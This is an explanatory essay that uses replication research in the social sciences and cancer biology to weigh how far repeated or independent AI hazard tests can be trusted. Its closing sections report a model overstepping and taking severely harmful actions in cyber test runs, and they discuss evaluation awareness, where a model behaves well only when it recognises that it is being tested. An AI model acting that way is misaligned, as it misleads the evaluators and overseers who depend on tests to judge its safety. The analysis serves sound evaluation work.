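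Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether the 2014 scores predicted the papers' later citation counts. Among the 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers that they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. Part of the difference may be statistical, because accepted papers all scored fairly well and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation. One rejected paper collected more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

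More consistent reviewing would not necessarily help. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references, and both would be wrong in the same way. Two laboratories that agree about a hazard may likewise share the same error.

### How often findings survive a repeat

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports the results of repeating 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant result, usually meaning one that chance would produce less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. Only 36% of the repeats found one, and their effects were on average half as large as the originals'.

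Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018) successfully replicated 13 of 21 experiments (62%) in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) explain in *Predicting replicability* that the 2018 team used larger samples. When a first attempt failed, the team collected more data until they had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the original size. The psychology project was more likely to miss an effect that was real but weaker than originally reported, so the higher success rate in the 2018 project does not show that these journals publish sounder work.

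In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but could complete only 50, from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the data needed to calculate the original effects and plan a large enough repeat were public for only four of the 193. In the completed repeats, 43% of the positive effects that the original papers reported as numbers were significant and in the same direction, and the typical effect was 85% smaller than the original.

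The newest and broadest project, part of SCORE, is *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026), which retested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. About 49% of the papers replicated by the usual criterion of a statistically significant result with the same pattern. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Small replication samples explain little of this, since most replications were almost certain to detect an effect of the size originally reported.

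The replication rate of "about half" depends heavily on what counts as success. SCORE applied 13 criteria, and its rate ranged from 29% to 75% depending on the criterion. The table shows five criteria that the cancer project also used. The cancer figures count effects, while the SCORE figures count papers.

| What counts as success | Cancer biology | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Original and repeat, pooled, give a significant result | 62% | 75% |
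| Repeat falls in the range that the original predicts for it | 58% | 51% |
| Repeat is significant and in the same direction | 43% | 49% |
| Repeat falls in the original's 95% confidence interval | 43% | 39% |
| Original falls in the repeat's 95% confidence interval | 18% | 29% |

Pooling gives the highest rates partly because it counts the original result as evidence for itself. The bottom criterion gets stricter as the repeat gets larger, because a larger study has a narrower interval. The criterion above it is easier to pass when the original is small and imprecise, because almost any repeat result falls inside such a wide interval. An AI developer that reports a score with a very wide margin of error gets the same advantage, since almost any outside result will be compatible with it.

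A failure rate of one half doesn't mean half of the original findings were false. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the SCORE data and found that one original study and one repeat often contain too little information to tell whether the original finding was true. Methods that combine the two and correct for likely bias in the original gave evidence of some effect in 59% to 81% of cases, but their estimates were much closer to the repeat's smaller effect than to the original's.

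### Which signs predicted success

Three analyses of overlapping sets of replication studies compared the results with what readers could have known beforehand. Gordon and colleagues examined forecasts by researchers. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, built a statistical model from features of the original studies. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, tested measures that universities use to judge staff, including the impact factor, which reflects how often a journal's papers are cited.

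| Public sign | Studies | How well it predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market among researchers | 103 | 73% correct |
| Survey of the same researchers | 103 | 66% correct |
| Statistical model | 131 | About 70% correct |
| Original p-value | 131 | Correlation of 0.38 |
| Original effect size | 131 | Correlation of 0.26 |
| Journal impact factor | 190 | Slightly negative, but inconclusive |
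| Citations to the paper | 190 | No relationship |
| Number of authors | 190 | No relationship |
| Prestige of the first author's institution | Up to 100 | No relationship |
| Citations to the first author | Up to 100 | No relationship |

The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, so a very low one is strong evidence. The model's predictions also improved with information about sample size and whether a study tested one factor or how two factors combine. The Open Science Collaboration also found that the strength of the original evidence predicted replication success better than the characteristics of the original or replication team did.

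Journal prestige did not predict whether findings replicated, perhaps because well-known journals favour surprising results. Dougherty and Horne found some indication that surprising findings replicate less often. A study summarised in *Pandora's Box* found that, among papers in top journals, those that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated. This conflicts with the table, which shows no relationship between citations and replication, but neither result supports using citations as a sign of quality.

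The skill of the people repeating a study may also matter less than one would expect. Protzko and Schooler (2020), in *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, compared 100 scientists who had each tried to repeat one of five studies. The scientists' h-index, a score based on publications and citations, had no relationship with whether they succeeded. But the h-index may be a poor measure of competence at repeating studies, like the market shares used to measure auditors' expertise.

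The signs that worked were only moderately informative. Altmejd and colleagues' model correctly identified 56% of the successful replications and 80% of the failures. A prediction of success therefore has a likelihood ratio of 56/20, or 2.8, which raises the probability of replication from the sample's average of 43% to about 68%. The model did equally well on a later set of studies, for which the team had registered its predictions in advance.

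In the prediction markets, researchers traded contracts that paid out if a repeat succeeded, so the price served as a forecast. The average price implied that 63% of repeats would succeed, but only 49% did. SCORE ran a similar market and a separate exercise in which groups discussed each claim. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports typical accuracies of 73% for the market and 68% for the groups, based on only 37 repeated studies.

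Much of the forecasters' skill may come from reading the original statistics. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports that forecasts based only on the original p-values were right 76% of the time, while prediction market prices were right 69% of the time after researchers had traded. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, researchers showed little sign of being able to predict the results of tests of 22 new hypotheses, which had no original p-values. The small number of hypotheses may also explain that result.

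Forecasters predict fairly well whether a finding will hold up when they can see how strong the evidence is. For a hazard test, that means seeing the number of questions, runs or participants and the margin of error. Experts who know only a confidential test's reputation may therefore struggle to judge it.

Automated forecasts have been less dependable. Three AI systems built for SCORE failed to separate findings that replicated from those that did not. Tyner's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* describes a public competition in which no team in the first round beat a forecast that gave every claim a 50% chance of replicating. All fifteen teams beat it in the second round, but only eight of fifteen did in the third, in August 2026.

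Open data is a good sign that a finding can be reproduced, which is a narrower test than replication. In SCORE's terms, reproducing a finding means repeating the same analysis on the same data, while replicating it requires new data. SCORE's researchers at least approximately reproduced 91% of papers when the original team had shared both data and code, compared with 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Sharing is a sign of careful work, but it also makes the analysis easier to repeat, so the gap overstates how much more careful the teams that shared were.

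It also matters which data a team shares. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report on checks of 64 recent articles in a leading psychology journal. The checkers could fully reproduce 58% of the articles when they started from the final dataset, but only 28% when they started from the raw data. The cleaning and exclusions before the final analysis are the hardest part to check. In an AI test, the equivalent steps include dropping faulty questions and deciding which failed runs to discard.

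AI may make such checks routine. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun the published code on the published data for 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. Some discrepancies may be trivial, so this doesn't mean that 78% of the articles are unreliable.

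### From one field or team to another

A field's past replication rate is a surprisingly poor guide to whether its next findings will hold up. An earlier project successfully repeated 11 of 18 economics experiments (61%), when the rate for psychology was 36%. In SCORE, economics had the lowest rate of any field, at about 43%, and education had the highest, at 63%, though differences of that size could easily arise by chance. The two economics samples also differed, since the earlier project covered laboratory experiments from two top journals and SCORE covered a much wider range of work.

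The ranking of fields also depends on the kind of check. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al.) compared SCORE's measures with one another. Education had the highest success rate when researchers tested findings with new data, but the lowest when they repeated the original analysis (25%). Economics had nearly the highest rate for repeated analyses (70%). Across all the papers, the other possible signs of credibility had a median correlation of 0.08 with these measures.

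It is harder to say how well one paper by a team predicts its next, because the projects mostly tested a single finding from each paper and did not follow teams over time. Suppose, as an invented example, that findings hold up 70% of the time for half of all teams and 30% of the time for the other half. If one finding by an unknown team holds up, the chance that the team's next finding also holds up rises from 50% to 58%. After three successes in a row, it is 67%. A single good result is weak evidence even when teams differ this much, and weaker still if the next study uses a different method. If an outsider confirms a developer's cyber test, that justifies only a little extra trust in its biology tests.

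### Repeating AI hazard tests

When someone claims to have replicated a hazard test, it matters a great deal whether they reran the same test on the same model, built a new test of the same hazard, or tried the test on a different model.

Rerunning a test catches mistakes in set-up, scoring and counting. This should be easier in AI than in psychology, where no repeat is ever exact, according to the SCORE researchers. An outsider with access to the model can ask it the same questions again in an afternoon. But small choices still affect scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, changing the answer format turned a tie between OpenAI's o3 and o1 into a nine-point lead for o3.

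Outsiders can also reanalyse a developer's records. METR did this with Anthropic's data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and would have worded the result differently. Analysts often get different results from the same data. When SCORE gave the data from 100 papers to independent analysts, only 34% of the reanalyses came very close to the original number, although 74% reached the same conclusion. A different figure from the same records shows how much the published figure depended on choices readers could not see, but it doesn't prove that the developer made a mistake.

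Building a new test takes more work but is usually more informative. When METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research, it relied partly on its own tests instead of the company's staff survey. Employees may misjudge a model, and METR's tests may have missed something, but there is no obvious reason for both to be wrong in the same way.

A new test can also produce a result in the same direction as the original but of a different size. Claude Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of runs in the British institute's cyber test, and took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs in the exercise that Anthropic built afterwards. The second result would count as a successful replication of the finding that the model misbehaves under SCORE's usual criterion, but not under a criterion based on size. The two exercises put the model in different conditions, so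 neither figure is a general rate of misbehaviour.

Testing a different model shows whether an old conclusion still applies, which is what a government or customer usually needs to know. But if a repeat of the Active Site laboratory trial with newer models found a large uplift, that alone would not show that the original trial was flawed.

### When agreement adds little

Developers' most reassuring results are often null results, such as no significant uplift, and these are easy to confirm. In the cancer project, 80% of original null effects held up by a majority of the criteria, compared with 40% of positive ones. A replication too small to detect an effect will match a null result whether or not that result is true. The Active Site trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two independent trials with that chance would both miss a real doubling 41% of the time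 (0.64²), so the agreement of the much smaller pilot at Los Alamos added little support for the null result.

Larger samples solve that problem, but not a flaw in the design. Errington and colleagues warn that a common shortcoming could invalidate an original experiment and every repeat of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous and that harmless models always pass. There is a 30% chance that the test's design cannot reveal the danger at all, perhaps because it gives the model too few tools. If the design works, each run still misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. A dangerous model then passes once with probability

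0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

and passes the same test twice with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2² ≈ 0.33. If a second team builds a test with the same error rates but unrelated weaknesses, the model passes both with probability 0.44² ≈ 0.19.

| What the model has passed | Chance that a dangerous model would do so | Remaining chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| One test, once | 44% | 10% |
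| The same test, twice | 33% | 8% |
| The same test, any number of times | At least 30% | At least 7% |
| Two tests with unrelated weaknesses | 19% | 5% |

A test with a new design provides stronger evidence here than many reruns of the same test, so it helps to know what the two tests had in common. If two teams use the same public questions, errors in the answer key can affect both results. If a developer supplies both the model and the recommended prompts, an outside team may repeat the developer's weak elicitation. Tests that use the same AI model to grade answers also share its blind spots, even if the teams have never communicated.

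Evaluation awareness is the hardest of these flaws to avoid. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could pass every team's tests, so ten careful teams could agree on a false conclusion. Disagreement is then more useful than agreement. If nine teams see nothing and the tenth gets the model to do something dangerous, a majority vote would be the wrong way to judge whether the model is safe.
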